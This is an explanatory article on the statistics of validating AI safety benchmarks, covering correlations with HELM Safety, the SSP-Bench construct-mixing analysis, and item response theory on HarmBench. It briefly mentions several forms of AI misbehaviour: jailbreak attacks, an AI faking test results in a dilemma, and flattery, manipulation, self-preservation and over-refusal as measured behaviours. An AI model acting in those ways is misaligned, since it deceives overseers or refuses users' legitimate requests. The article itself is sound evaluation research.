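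Recent comparisons tend to use HELM Safety v1.0, introduced in *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, November 2024). It combines five existing benchmarks covering six risk categories: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

| Benchmark | Items | What the model faces |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 | Multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | Short, plainly unsafe requests |
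| HarmBench | 321 | Harmful requests, such as for help with fraud |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 38,961 | Conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful replies |
| XSTest | 450 | Unsafe requests mixed with innocent ones that sound unsafe |

BBQ's score is the share of correct answers. On the other four benchmarks, two LLM judges (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) grade each reply, and the suite averages their grades. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the five, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means safer, so the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests count as much as the 58,492 questions of BBQ. Averaging the five scores does not establish that they measure a single construct. Both judges were among the 24 models that Kaiyom and colleagues tested. If a new benchmark also uses GPT-4o as a judge, some of its agreement with HELM may be a method effect of the shared judge.

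HELM also hosts a leaderboard for AIR-Bench, a benchmark based on risks named in company policies and government regulations. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists scores from that leaderboard for one model from each of eight companies, ranging from 0.40 for Grok 4 to 0.93 for GPT-5. An author who reports a correlation "with HELM" therefore needs to name the leaderboard, the version and the column.

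HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers keep the code and leaderboards available but will not add new evaluations. The models scored on both HELM and any new benchmark will therefore be ageing ones, many of which their providers will withdraw. Agreement between the two benchmarks on those models is weak evidence that they would agree on newer ones, which may have learned to handle the published prompts without becoming safer in general.

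A developer can still run the HELM Safety code on a newer model, but the tests depend on outside services. If OpenAI withdraws the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, a different judge will have to grade the replies, and the new scores may not be comparable with the old. Saturation is also a problem, and Kaiyom and colleagues warned in 2024 that the top scores were already high enough to suggest it. If newer models all score around 0.97, their ranking is mostly noise.

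### Computing the correlation and its interval

The developer first lists the models that have scores on both measures and checks that the versions match. Kaiyom and colleagues, for instance, stress that their top-ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the June 2024 release, not the October 2024 one. The list should also include models that were not used in building the new benchmark. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which tests whether language models can construct benchmarks, reports agreement separately for pairs of models that the builder could see and pairs with at least one held-out model.

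Next, the developer makes sure that a higher score means a safer model on both benchmarks. This is true of HELM Safety, but many benchmarks report the percentage of attacks that succeed, where higher means less safe. The developer subtracts such a score from 100, since otherwise a correlation of 0.8 would appear as −0.8.

The developer then replaces each score with its rank and correlates the two lists of ranks. Tied models get the average of the ranks they occupy, so two models that share third and fourth place each get 3.5. The shortcut formula based on squared rank differences is only approximate when there are ties, so the right calculation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

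The last step is to attach an interval, and the usual method comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher. The sampling distribution of a correlation is lopsided near 1, so Fisher transformed r to a scale where it is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3).

With 10 models and a correlation of 0.8, Fisher's z is ½ ln 9, or 1.099, and its standard error is 1/√7, or 0.378. The 95% interval for z is 1.099 ± 1.96 × 0.378, or 0.358 to 1.839, which converts back to a correlation of about 0.34 to 0.95. The result is compatible with anything from a fairly weak relation to near-perfect agreement. A common adjustment for rank correlations widens the interval to about 0.24 to 0.96. With 50 models and the same correlation, the unadjusted Fisher interval would be 0.67 to 0.88.

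### Why ten models may count as four

Fisher's method assumes the models are independent observations. Models from one family share training data and methods, and sometimes one is a modified copy of another, so a fifth Llama model adds much less information than the first model from a new developer. HELM Safety originally covered 24 models from nine developers, and 14 of those models were from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

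Models from the same family can be very similar in which questions they answer correctly. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) compares 20 variants from one controlled family and finds that the correlation between two variants' patterns of right and wrong answers ranges from 0.85 to 0.94 across all 190 pairs. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families for 17 models that answer questions about images. It estimates that when these 17 models vote on answers, they provide as much information as fewer than three independent models.

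These correlations are across questions, so they do not convert directly into a corrected sample size for comparing two benchmarks. In an extreme case, if the ten models above came from four families and the members of each family had identical scores, the effective sample size would be 4. The interval around 0.8 would then run from −0.70 to above 0.99.

One remedy is to choose more varied models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a panel of 114 models, and no two have answer patterns that correlate at 0.8 or more. Another remedy is to resample whole clusters. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends this for repeated responses from one model, and the method also applies to families of models. The researcher draws families at random with replacement, recalculates the correlation, repeats this thousands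 of times and reports the middle 95% of the results.

When there are very few independent models, the workflow treats comparisons as descriptions of those models only. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) does this with five models and reports Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.60 against one outside benchmark and 0.00 against another, but five models give only ten pairs.

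### SSP-Bench

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) reported almost no correlation between an established safety ranking and a new one. Deniz and colleagues argue that fixed sets of prompts have become too easy and too well known, and that a benchmark should generate new ones. For the safety part, a language model writes harmful requests based on a database of AI incidents and existing adversarial prompts. Automated checks remove unsuitable requests. Three small models answer the rest, and their results guide the next round of writing. A larger panel of models then answers every candidate, and an algorithm selects the final set, giving most weight to prompts that split the panel. This process reduced 4,656 candidates to 1,768 prompts. An LLM judge marks each reply as safe or unsafe.

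The fixed (or "static") ranking came from aiXamine, a leaderboard the same three researchers built earlier with colleagues. They chose it partly because it and HELM ranked the 14 models they shared similarly, with rho between 0.72 and 0.84. aiXamine's safety score averages nine tests. The gap between the best and worst models was 47.7 points on the new prompts, compared with 14.1 on aiXamine. Some of the extra spread arose because the algorithm looked for prompts that separate models.

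About half of all pairs were in the same order in both safety rankings, as expected by chance (tau = −0.016, rho = −0.044). Deniz and colleagues then compared the new scores with each of the nine tests.

| Static test | Type | Rho with new safety score |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Refusal | 0.830 |
| LlamaGuard-4 | Refusal | 0.780 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | Refusal | 0.705 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Refusal | 0.556 |
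| Simple Safety | Refusal | 0.537 |
| LlamaGuard-2 | Refusal | 0.496 |
| LlamaGuard-1 | Refusal | 0.261 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Moderation | −0.233 |
| Perspective API | Moderation | −0.321 |
| Average of the seven refusal tests | | 0.851 |
| Average of the two moderation tests | | −0.193 |
| Average of all nine | | −0.044 |

The refusal tests check whether a model turns down a harmful request. The moderation tests run the model's output through a classifier for harmful language. The aggregate score averages these two constructs, which rank the models differently, and the differences cancel out. Deniz and colleagues call this problem "construct mixing."

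It may seem odd that two tests could cancel seven. Let R be the refusal average, M the moderation average and D the new safety score. If the nine tests have equal weight, the aggregate A satisfies

cov(A, D) = (7/9) cov(R, D) + (2/9) cov(M, D).

The ordinary correlations with D are 0.842 for R and −0.456 for M, so the two terms cancel when M varies about 6.5 times as much across models as R does. That is plausible when most models do well on the refusal tests and a few do very badly on moderation. The Qwen 3.5 models score only about 42% on OpenAI Moderation, which alone lowers their aggregate score by 58/9, or 6.4 points. The top ten models on aiXamine are within 2.4 points of one another.

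Deniz and colleagues attribute the low moderation scores to frequent refusals, which leave a classifier little text to score. This is puzzling, because a short refusal should give the classifier nothing to flag. The classifier might instead be flagging reasoning that discusses a harmful request. In their privacy results, Qwen 3.5 models printed their reasoning before the answer, and a simple text-matching rule penalised them for private details in the reasoning even when the answer left those details out. If moderation scores are affected in the same way, they partly reflect how a model formats its output.

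The five Qwen 3.5 models hold the five lowest places on aiXamine's safety ranking and five of the top seven on the new one. Across all 24 models that Deniz and colleagues list, rho is about −0.14. (Their own figures seem to use 20 models, since they mention 190 pairs.) Rho rises to about 0.22 if one Qwen 3.5 model represents all five, and to about 0.36 if the family is excluded. The agreement is still weak, but the near-zero figure is due in large part to counting one family five times.

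### Did the subset come after the data?

The correlation rose from −0.044 to 0.851 when Deniz and colleagues dropped the two tests, out of nine, with the lowest correlations. The rise would mean little if they had chosen those tests only because they disagreed with the rest. But they also had a reason that does not depend on the correlations, since the two dropped tests scan text for harmful language, which is a different task from grading a refusal. There are 36 ways to choose two tests from nine, so if the type of test had no bearing on the results, the two moderation tests would rank lowest only once in 36 times. This calculation is rough because four of the nine tests are versions of LlamaGuard, but it suggests that the difference between the two types of test is not just luck.

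Choosing the subset afterwards weakens the conclusion, though. The paper describes the breakdown as a response to disagreement between rankings, and the 95% interval for the refusal-only tau (0.48 to 0.84) does not account for that search. Deniz and colleagues repeated the analysis on two subsets of the prompts and got a tau of about 0.73 on each. This shows that the result does not depend on one kind of prompt, but it doesn't test the split on new data because the models and static scores were the same. The moderation average was also close to zero on both subsets, so the evidence that moderation scores correlate negatively with the new ranking is weak.

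A comparison with HELM Safety offered a better test, because other researchers had built it. It covered ten models, and these are the correlations with the new safety score:

| Measure | Rho |
|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.807 |
| HarmBench | 0.794 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.588 |
| BBQ | 0.139 |
| XSTest | −0.636 |
| HELM Safety mean | 0.770 |
| HELM refusal-only average | 0.721 |
| aiXamine aggregate, same ten models | 0.636 |

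Deniz and colleagues read this as a replication of construct mixing, and XSTest gives that reading some support. It penalises models for refusing innocent requests, so it counteracts the harmful-request tests in the same average. But the overall results don't fit the same pattern. HELM's full mean agreed with the new ranking slightly better than its refusal-only average did, so removing the unrelated bias test did not improve agreement. This may be because the refusal-only average appears to include XSTest. The aiXamine aggregate, which had no correlation with the new scores in the main analysis, reached 0.636 on these ten models, none of which is a Qwen model. The check therefore gives moderate convergent evidence for SSP-Bench, but it doesn't show that safety leaderboards in general suffer from the near-total cancellation seen on aiXamine.

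Even the convergent evidence needs some caution. By Fisher's method, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.770 runs from 0.27 to 0.94. Four of the ten models come from OpenAI. The appendix lists Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash as the versions tested on SSP-Bench, but the correlation uses HELM's scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. The paper also reports inconsistent safety rates for Gemma-3-27B, with 85.5% in the main ranking and 13.5% in a comparison of two judges, where it comes last.

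The correlation of 0.851 also has a problem with discriminant validity, in Campbell and Fiske's sense. On the new prompts, the rate of refusing harmful requests correlates at 0.836 with the rate of refusing innocent ones. SSP-Bench's safety score therefore correlates with a measure of over-refusal almost as strongly as with other measures of refusing harm, so it may be measuring a general readiness to refuse. Deniz and colleagues acknowledge the link and attribute it to how companies train their models. They may be right, but a user who picks the top-ranked model could still get one that refuses many harmless questions.

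### Value priorities and HarmBench

A developer can also correlate a new measure with one part of HELM Safety, which avoids the problem of a mixed average. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions. In one, the system discovers that another AI has been faking test results, but exposing it would halt promising trials for terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labelled each action with the values behind it, from a list of 16. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action over those behind the other, and Chiu and colleagues used these wins to give each value in each model an Elo rating, as in chess.

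They then correlated each value's rating with HarmBench scores for 28 models from the HELM Safety leaderboard. Six of the 16 correlations were significant at the 5% level. Models that gave more priority to privacy (0.51), truthfulness (0.43) and respect (0.40) tended to be safer on HarmBench, while those that gave more priority to sustainability (−0.55), learning (−0.49) and care (−0.48) tended to be less safe.

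The other ten correlations were not significant: freedom (0.36), cooperation (−0.32), equal treatment (0.29), professionalism (0.24), adaptability (−0.24), justice (0.16), wisdom (−0.12), protection (−0.11), creativity (−0.11) and communication (0.02). Some of these values had looked important within the dilemmas. An action associated with creativity was 2.89 times as likely to involve seeking power as one that was not, but a model's creativity rating barely correlated with its HarmBench score. With 28 models, a correlation needs to reach about 0.37 to be significant, and respect was just above that threshold while freedom was just below it.

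Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16 tests, so six suggest that some of the correlations are real. However, the ratings are not independent, because one value can win only if another loses. Under a strict (Bonferroni) correction, only sustainability would remain significant. The interval around the privacy correlation runs from 0.17 to 0.74, and it treats the models as unrelated, although at least seven come from OpenAI and five from Google.

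Chiu and colleagues say that values can "predict" unseen risky behaviour, but their evidence is a correlation across models whose HarmBench scores were already public. A stronger test would fix the six values and their directions now, then check whether they rank new models correctly. Valuing privacy and refusing to help a fraudster are different constructs, so the comparison is evidence that the two are related but not quite convergent evidence. Even the strongest relation accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank.

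### What a high correlation permits an author to say

Suppose a new benchmark correlates at 0.8 with HELM Safety across 30 varied models. Its author can report the correlation with its interval and say that the two benchmarks rank these models similarly, as one would expect if both measured the same kind of safety. The correlation alone can't show whether the scores move together because of harmfulness, a readiness to refuse, or general capability. A high score also doesn't mean that a model is safe. Kaiyom and colleagues say that HELM Safety cannot establish this, and in their tests, adding automated jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's safeguards) lowered HarmBench scores by an average of 25.9%.

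With a correlation of 0.98, the new benchmark's ranking of these models would add almost nothing to HELM's, even though the higher correlation might look better. Only about 4% of the variation in rank would be unshared, and some of that is noise. The new benchmark could still be worth having if it costs less to run or keeps working after HELM's judges are no longer available.

Developers more often promise that a new benchmark will separate the top models, which HELM scores almost the same. Near-perfect agreement with HELM is then a bad sign, because HELM's order among those models is largely noise and a better measure should not reproduce it. Agreement should be strong across the full range of models but weak near the top. To show that the new order near the top is correct, developers would need evidence from outside both benchmarks, such as how often each model gives harmful help in actual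 use.

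## What HELM's own harm score measures

A correlation with HELM Safety is only as informative as HELM Safety itself. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used the suite's public results to check whether its harm scores could reflect a single attribute they call *harmful refusal*, a model's tendency to turn down dangerous or forbidden requests. They followed Borsboom and colleagues, who hold that a test can measure an attribute only if the attribute exists.

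### Saturation in HELM Safety

Stewart and colleagues downloaded version 1.17.0, then the latest release, in June 2026. It listed 87 models, 81 of which had complete results. Four of the suite's five benchmarks include harmful requests. Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both of HELM's LLM judges gave it the top mark.

Even under this strict rule, the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94 on AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest, compared with 0.67 on HarmBench. Nearly every model passes nearly every item in the first three, so they are saturated and can't rank the models. Saturation isn't always a fault, though. Kaiyom and colleagues chose SimpleSafetyTests as a rough lower bound that one hopes every model passes.

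HarmBench therefore largely determines the overall ranking. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores for six models from the previous release:

| Model | HarmBench | Lowest and highest of the other four | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.91 |
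| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.84 |

Before rounding, GPT-5's overall score is 0.144 higher than Grok 4's. HarmBench accounts for 0.116 of that (a gap of 0.58 divided by five), or about 80%. Across models like these, a correlation with HELM Safety therefore mostly reflects a correlation with HarmBench.

HELM also runs HarmBench differently than its creators did. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* data page, the original evaluation applies 16 attack methods to each request and uses its own classifier to grade the replies. HELM sends each request directly. Kaiyom and colleagues wrote that they chose HarmBench to measure how well jailbreaks work, but the leaderboard scores are weak evidence about that.

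### Item response theory

Suppose a model passes most direct requests for harmful help but fails most requests hidden in a longer text. The two kinds of item might measure different attributes, or they might measure the same one, with the hidden requests being harder. One model's pass rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Stewart and colleagues used *item response theory*, a family of statistical models also used for exams such as the Graduate Record Examination.

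The theory gives each AI model a *latent ability*, θ, which nobody observes directly. Here "ability" means the tendency to refuse. Each item has a *difficulty*, b, and a *discrimination*, a. In the two-parameter logistic model, the probability that an AI model passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

An AI model passes an item with probability 0.5 when its θ equals the item's b. For an item with b = 0 and a = 1, a model with θ = 1 passes with probability 0.73 and one with θ = −1 passes with probability 0.27. If a = 2, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, so the item separates the two models more sharply. Raising b makes the item harder and lowers both probabilities.

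A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations by finding the values that best fit the whole table of passes and failures. Discriminations are hard to estimate from a small number of AI models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study by independent researchers and the UK AI Security Institute, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) split their models in half and estimated the values separately for each half. The 25 HarmBench items that discriminated best in one half kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 76%.

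Researchers can test whether a single ability explains the scores. If it does, and every item's discrimination is positive, a model with a higher θ has a better chance of passing *every* item, however much the items differ in difficulty. If model X passes 90% of direct requests and 50% of hidden ones, while model Y passes 70% and 20%, one ability can explain the results, because the hidden requests may simply be harder. But if model Z passes 60% of direct requests and 80% of hidden ones, X does better on direct requests and Z does better on hidden ones. Unless this is due to chance, describing each model takes at least two abilities. The formula then replaces a(θ − b) with a sum of such terms, one for each ability.

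### One dimension against several

HarmBench has 400 items in this release. Stewart and colleagues dropped two items whose results never varied and used the remaining 398. On each of five random splits, they fitted their statistical models to 80% of the answers and predicted the other 20%. They measured error by *log-loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the statistical model gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and guessing 50% every time would score 0.693. The last column below converts each log-loss back into a typical value of p (the geometric mean).

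| Statistical model | Log-loss on held-out answers | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, basic two-parameter model | 0.470 | 62.5% |
| One dimension, equal discriminations (Rasch model) | 0.330 | 71.9% |
| One dimension, with a minimum pass probability for each item | 0.322 | 72.5% |
| Two to ten unnamed dimensions | 0.282–0.287 | about 75% |
| Three named factors | 0.258 | 77.3% |
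| Seven named factors | 0.255 | 77.5% |

The three named factors are HarmBench's own types of request. The 199 *standard* items ask for something harmful directly, the 99 *contextual* items place the request in a longer scenario, and the 100 *copyright* items ask for protected text such as song lyrics or passages from books. The seven factors are HarmBench's subject areas, including cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm. Stewart and colleagues prefer three factors because seven predict hardly any better and require estimating many more values, but they don't claim that three is the true number.

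The 0.470 figure probably overstates the evidence against a single dimension. The Rasch model is a special case of the basic model in which all discriminations are equal, so the basic model should fit the training answers at least as well. The published fit statistics imply that it fitted them much worse, which suggests a problem with the estimation. The fairer comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258. The three-factor model did better in that comparison on all five splits, by 0.060 to 0.067.

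Copyright is the most distinct factor. It correlates at 0.451 with the standard factor and 0.603 with the contextual one, while those two correlate with each other at 0.785. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. A model that never memorised the lyrics can pass even if it has no tendency to refuse.

They then removed the copyright items to see whether the rest measured one thing. Two factors still did better than one on all five new splits, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. The one-factor model was the basic version that had done so badly on the full set, and a better version might have narrowed the gap. The evidence that standard and contextual requests measure different attributes is therefore much weaker than the strong evidence that copyright differs from the rest.

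A single dimension also predicts the results well. The AIMS Lab fitted a Rasch model to HELM's results for the same 81 models and 400 items. When one pass and one failure were picked at random from the held-out answers, the fitted model gave the pass a higher probability of success 92% of the time. One number is a reasonable summary of which models pass which HarmBench items, but it doesn't measure only the refusal of harmful requests.

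The 81 models are a small and closely related sample. Claude Opus 4 appears both with and without extended thinking, for example, and two of IBM's Granite models appear with and without an added safety filter. Because Stewart and colleagues held out individual answers rather than whole models, a statistical model could predict one entry's missing answers partly from the answers of a nearly identical entry. The results therefore show little about how well the three factors would fit models from a new developer.

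A more lenient pass rule might also change the pattern. Under the current rule, a reply that one judge marks slightly below perfect counts as a failure, just like a reply with working malware. If the judges are stricter about copyright than about other harms when they grade some models' style of reply, that difference could also look like a separate dimension. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original classifier.

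### Equal ability, different developers

If harmful refusal alone determines the answers, models of equal ability should be equally likely to pass each item, regardless of who built them. An item shows *differential item functioning* when test-takers of equal ability have different chances of passing it because they belong to different groups. For example, an arithmetic question about cricket scores may be easier for English pupils than for American pupils who are just as good at arithmetic. A gap in the groups' average scores isn't enough to show differential item functioning, since one group may be better at the subject.

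Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, because only these two developers met their minimum of eight models. Their main check, the Mantel-Haenszel method, sorts models into three bands of estimated ability and compares the developers within each band. Suppose six of eight OpenAI models in a band pass an item, and two of four Anthropic models do. The odds of passing are 3 to 1 for OpenAI and 1 to 1 for Anthropic, so the odds ratio is 3. The method then combines the results from all the bands into one odds ratio per item.

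With hundreds of items, some large ratios will appear by chance. Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference and recorded the most extreme item in each. They flagged a real item only if it was more extreme than 95% of those recorded items, so even one flag would be unlikely by chance. They also ran a logistic regression that treated ability as a continuous variable.

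| How they matched the models | Flags, Mantel-Haenszel | Flags, regression |
|---|---|---|
| One HarmBench ability | 13 | 17 |
| Separate abilities for standard, contextual and copyright items | 1 | 2 |
| Separate abilities for the seven subject areas | 2 | 5 |

Combining different attributes in one score can produce flags like these. If one developer's models do better on copyright and another's on contextual requests, matching on the total score pairs models with different strengths. Copyright items then seem to favour the first developer and contextual items the second. Matching on each type of item separately removes the effect.

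Stewart and colleagues say the drop in flags fits this explanation, but they decline to conclude that it is the cause, or that the developers' models don't really differ. The finer abilities are estimated from the same items that the check examines, so if OpenAI's models do handle cybercrime requests differently, an ability estimated from cybercrime items can absorb the difference and hide it. Most of the flags that remained under the seven-way matching were also on cybercrime items.

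Their looser results support this caution. When they judged each item against its own 5% cutoff, the Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 94 items with models matched on the single ability and 50 with models matched on the three separate ones, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Finer matching therefore reduced the differences between developers but did not eliminate them. However, models from the same developer are closely related, so the number of flags may overstate the evidence.

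None of this shows that either developer's models are safer. A second comparison shows that two groups can differ greatly in average pass rate without any item meeting the strict standard for differential functioning. Closed models, which are available only through their developers, had an average pass rate of 0.776, against 0.507 for models whose weights are public. The closed models refused more overall, and the pattern across items was about what their higher ability would predict.

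### Three dimensions of safety, or one

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for dimensions across eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They collected answers from 192 models, estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, and analysed the correlations among these abilities for the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

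Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and another refusal benchmark, SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89. Both had strong negative correlations, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01), while contextual harm was moderately related to it (0.65). The researchers consider at least two dimensions well supported, but say they can't decide between two and three.

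The factor names may also mislead. The "truthfulness" factor rests on TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, but Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The factors also match how the benchmarks score replies. All four benchmarks on the strictness factor use a language model as judge. The two on the contextual-harm factor, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only ones that search replies for set phrases. The two on the truthfulness factor use smaller trained scoring models. Some of the separation between factors may therefore be a method effect.

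Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as flattery, manipulation, protecting privacy and accepting correction. Many scenarios put pressure on the model over several turns. One tests whether the model gives in when a user with a hopeless business plan keeps citing his credentials. Claude Opus 4.5 rated every model on a scale of 1 to 5.

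Petrova and Burden applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variance. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%. About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, with a mean of 0.54. They concluded that there is a general alignment factor, similar to the general factor in human intelligence tests.

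The exception was self-preservation, whose loading on the factor was −0.113. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preservation. But their scoring guide gives a high mark for *supporting* a kill switch, so the negative loading would, if anything, suggest that better-aligned models show more of it. With 24 models and a correlation this small, the true value could easily be zero.

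The choice of items explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. None of the 37 behaviours is over-refusal. Adding OR-Bench-Hard to a set of refusal tests changes what their common dimension means, but doesn't necessarily add a new one, because a single dimension can produce a strong negative correlation. If the models that refuse harmful requests most often also refuse innocent ones most often, the common dimension is strictness, and no model is best at everything. TruthfulQA does add a dimension, because its scores are nearly unrelated to strictness.

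A narrower set of items can make a single dimension more likely. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, analysed refusals of harmful requests in ten languages. On the MultiJail dataset, the first dimension captured 7.4 times as much variance as the second, and they took this as good evidence for a single dimension. On the XSafety dataset, the ratio was 3.3, barely above their threshold of 3. Their 61 test-takers came from only 16 models, many of them run at several randomness settings.

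The sample of 24 models ranges from Mistral Small 3.2 to Claude Opus 4.5. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that developers may train for many good behaviours at once, which would make the behaviours rise together even if they had separate causes. The sample is also too small to reveal a modest second factor. Random data for that many models and 37 behaviours can produce a first component that explains 14% of the variance, so a real second component at 7.8% is hard to tell from noise.

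Method effects could push the two studies' results in opposite directions. Petrova and Burden used a single judge, and a halo effect in its scores would raise every correlation. On 50 conversations, the judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.84, but it rarely agreed with people about which specific faults a reply had. The eight benchmarks in the other study used several kinds of scorer, which would tend to make abilities look more separate than they are.

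The researchers also asked different questions. Petrova and Burden measured how much variance one dimension captures, while Stewart and colleagues asked whether more dimensions improve prediction. One dimension can capture much of the variance even when adding more improves prediction a lot. For example, the three HarmBench factors have pairwise correlations of 0.785, 0.451 and 0.603. A principal component analysis of those correlations gives a first component with about 75% of the variance, which is higher than the 60.2% that Petrova and Burden reported, so by their approach HarmBench would have a strong general factor. The comparison is rough because the HarmBench correlations are between estimated factors, not raw scores.

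Correlations also can't settle whether a general factor exists. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, explains that two related abilities can produce exactly the same correlations as one general ability plus two specific ones. To choose between these accounts, researchers would need other evidence, such as whether training a model only to refuse cybercrime requests also makes it more honest.

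### Two models with the same average

Suppose we test two models on a version of HarmBench with 200 standard, 100 contextual and 100 copyright items. These counts are invented, but their proportions are close to HarmBench's.

| | Standard | Contextual | Copyright | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 190 of 200 | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 280 of 400 (70%) |
| Model B | 120 of 200 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 280 of 400 (70%) |

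Model A refuses nearly every direct request for dangerous help but readily recites copyrighted song lyrics. Model B complies with 40% of the direct requests but never reproduces copyrighted text, perhaps because it has memorised very little. HarmBench gives them the same score. If they also do equally well on the other four benchmarks in HELM Safety, their overall HELM Safety scores are the same too.

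A new benchmark of dangerous requests should give A a much higher score than B. If it scored them equally, it would agree better with HELM but be a worse measure of what its developer wanted to measure.

A high correlation is also easier to get than it looks. Let H be the HarmBench average, with half its weight on standard items and a quarter each on contextual and copyright items. If the three factors vary equally across models, their reported correlations give H a standard deviation of 0.871. The correlation between H and a perfect measure of copyright behaviour is then

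(0.5 × 0.451 + 0.25 × 0.603 + 0.25 × 1) / 0.871 ≈ 0.72.

The same calculation gives 0.93 for a perfect measure of the standard factor and 0.91 for the contextual one. In practice, noise would lower all three figures. So a benchmark containing only copyright requests could correlate with HarmBench at around 0.7, and a developer could mistake this for evidence that the benchmark measures refusal of dangerous requests. The link that Chiu and colleagues found between models' value priorities and HarmBench is open to a similar doubt, because their correlations do not show which kinds of item were responsible.

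Developers can check this because HELM publishes results for each item. The developer of a benchmark on dangerous requests could predict that its scores will correlate least with the copyright items, then calculate separate correlations with the standard, contextual and copyright items. If the three correlations are similar, the new benchmark probably measures whatever the three types of item have in common, not a specific tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

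## Fifty-six benchmarks compared by concept and by format

HarmBench combines at least two attributes under one name. Benchmarks with different names can also measure the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for both problems in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the largest application so far of Campbell and Fiske's logic to AI benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then checked whether benchmarks of the same concept rank the models alike and benchmarks of different concepts rank them differently.

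### From 56 benchmarks to 48

Most of the benchmarks came from HELM and from SafetyPrompts, a review of safety datasets. Seventeen test capability and 39 test safety. The models belong to 31 families, from Llama 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered up to 1,000 items per benchmark. The prompts contained no worked examples, and the temperature was set to 1, which leaves some randomness in the answers.

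Developers often describe only loosely what their benchmarks measure, so Desai and colleagues took a short phrase from each benchmark's paper and grouped similar phrases under an "assigned concept". For HELM's benchmarks they used HELM's own categories where they could. This gave four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety concepts (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias).

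Some of the groups are fairly mixed. "Unsafe behaviour" includes both a test of flattery and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A model can flatter its users and still score poorly on WMDP, so weak agreement within this group would not be surprising.

Desai and colleagues then dropped eight benchmarks. Four were saturated, meaning that the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range. The other four required an exact match with a stored answer, and the study's ranking of three models on them differed from HELM's. Such differences can arise when a prompt conflicts with the stored answers. The prompt for bAbI, one of the four, asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items had two-word answers such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

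### Adapting the matrix

Campbell and Fiske's design requires every trait to be measured by every method. Nobody planned these benchmarks as a set, so most of the combinations don't exist. For example, nearly all the refusal benchmarks use an LLM judge and none of the reasoning benchmarks do. Desai and colleagues therefore calculated the rank correlation for every pair of benchmarks, then compared the average for pairs that share a concept with the average for pairs that don't. They also didn't have to treat any one established benchmark as the standard this way. They resampled whole families of models to get confidence intervals.

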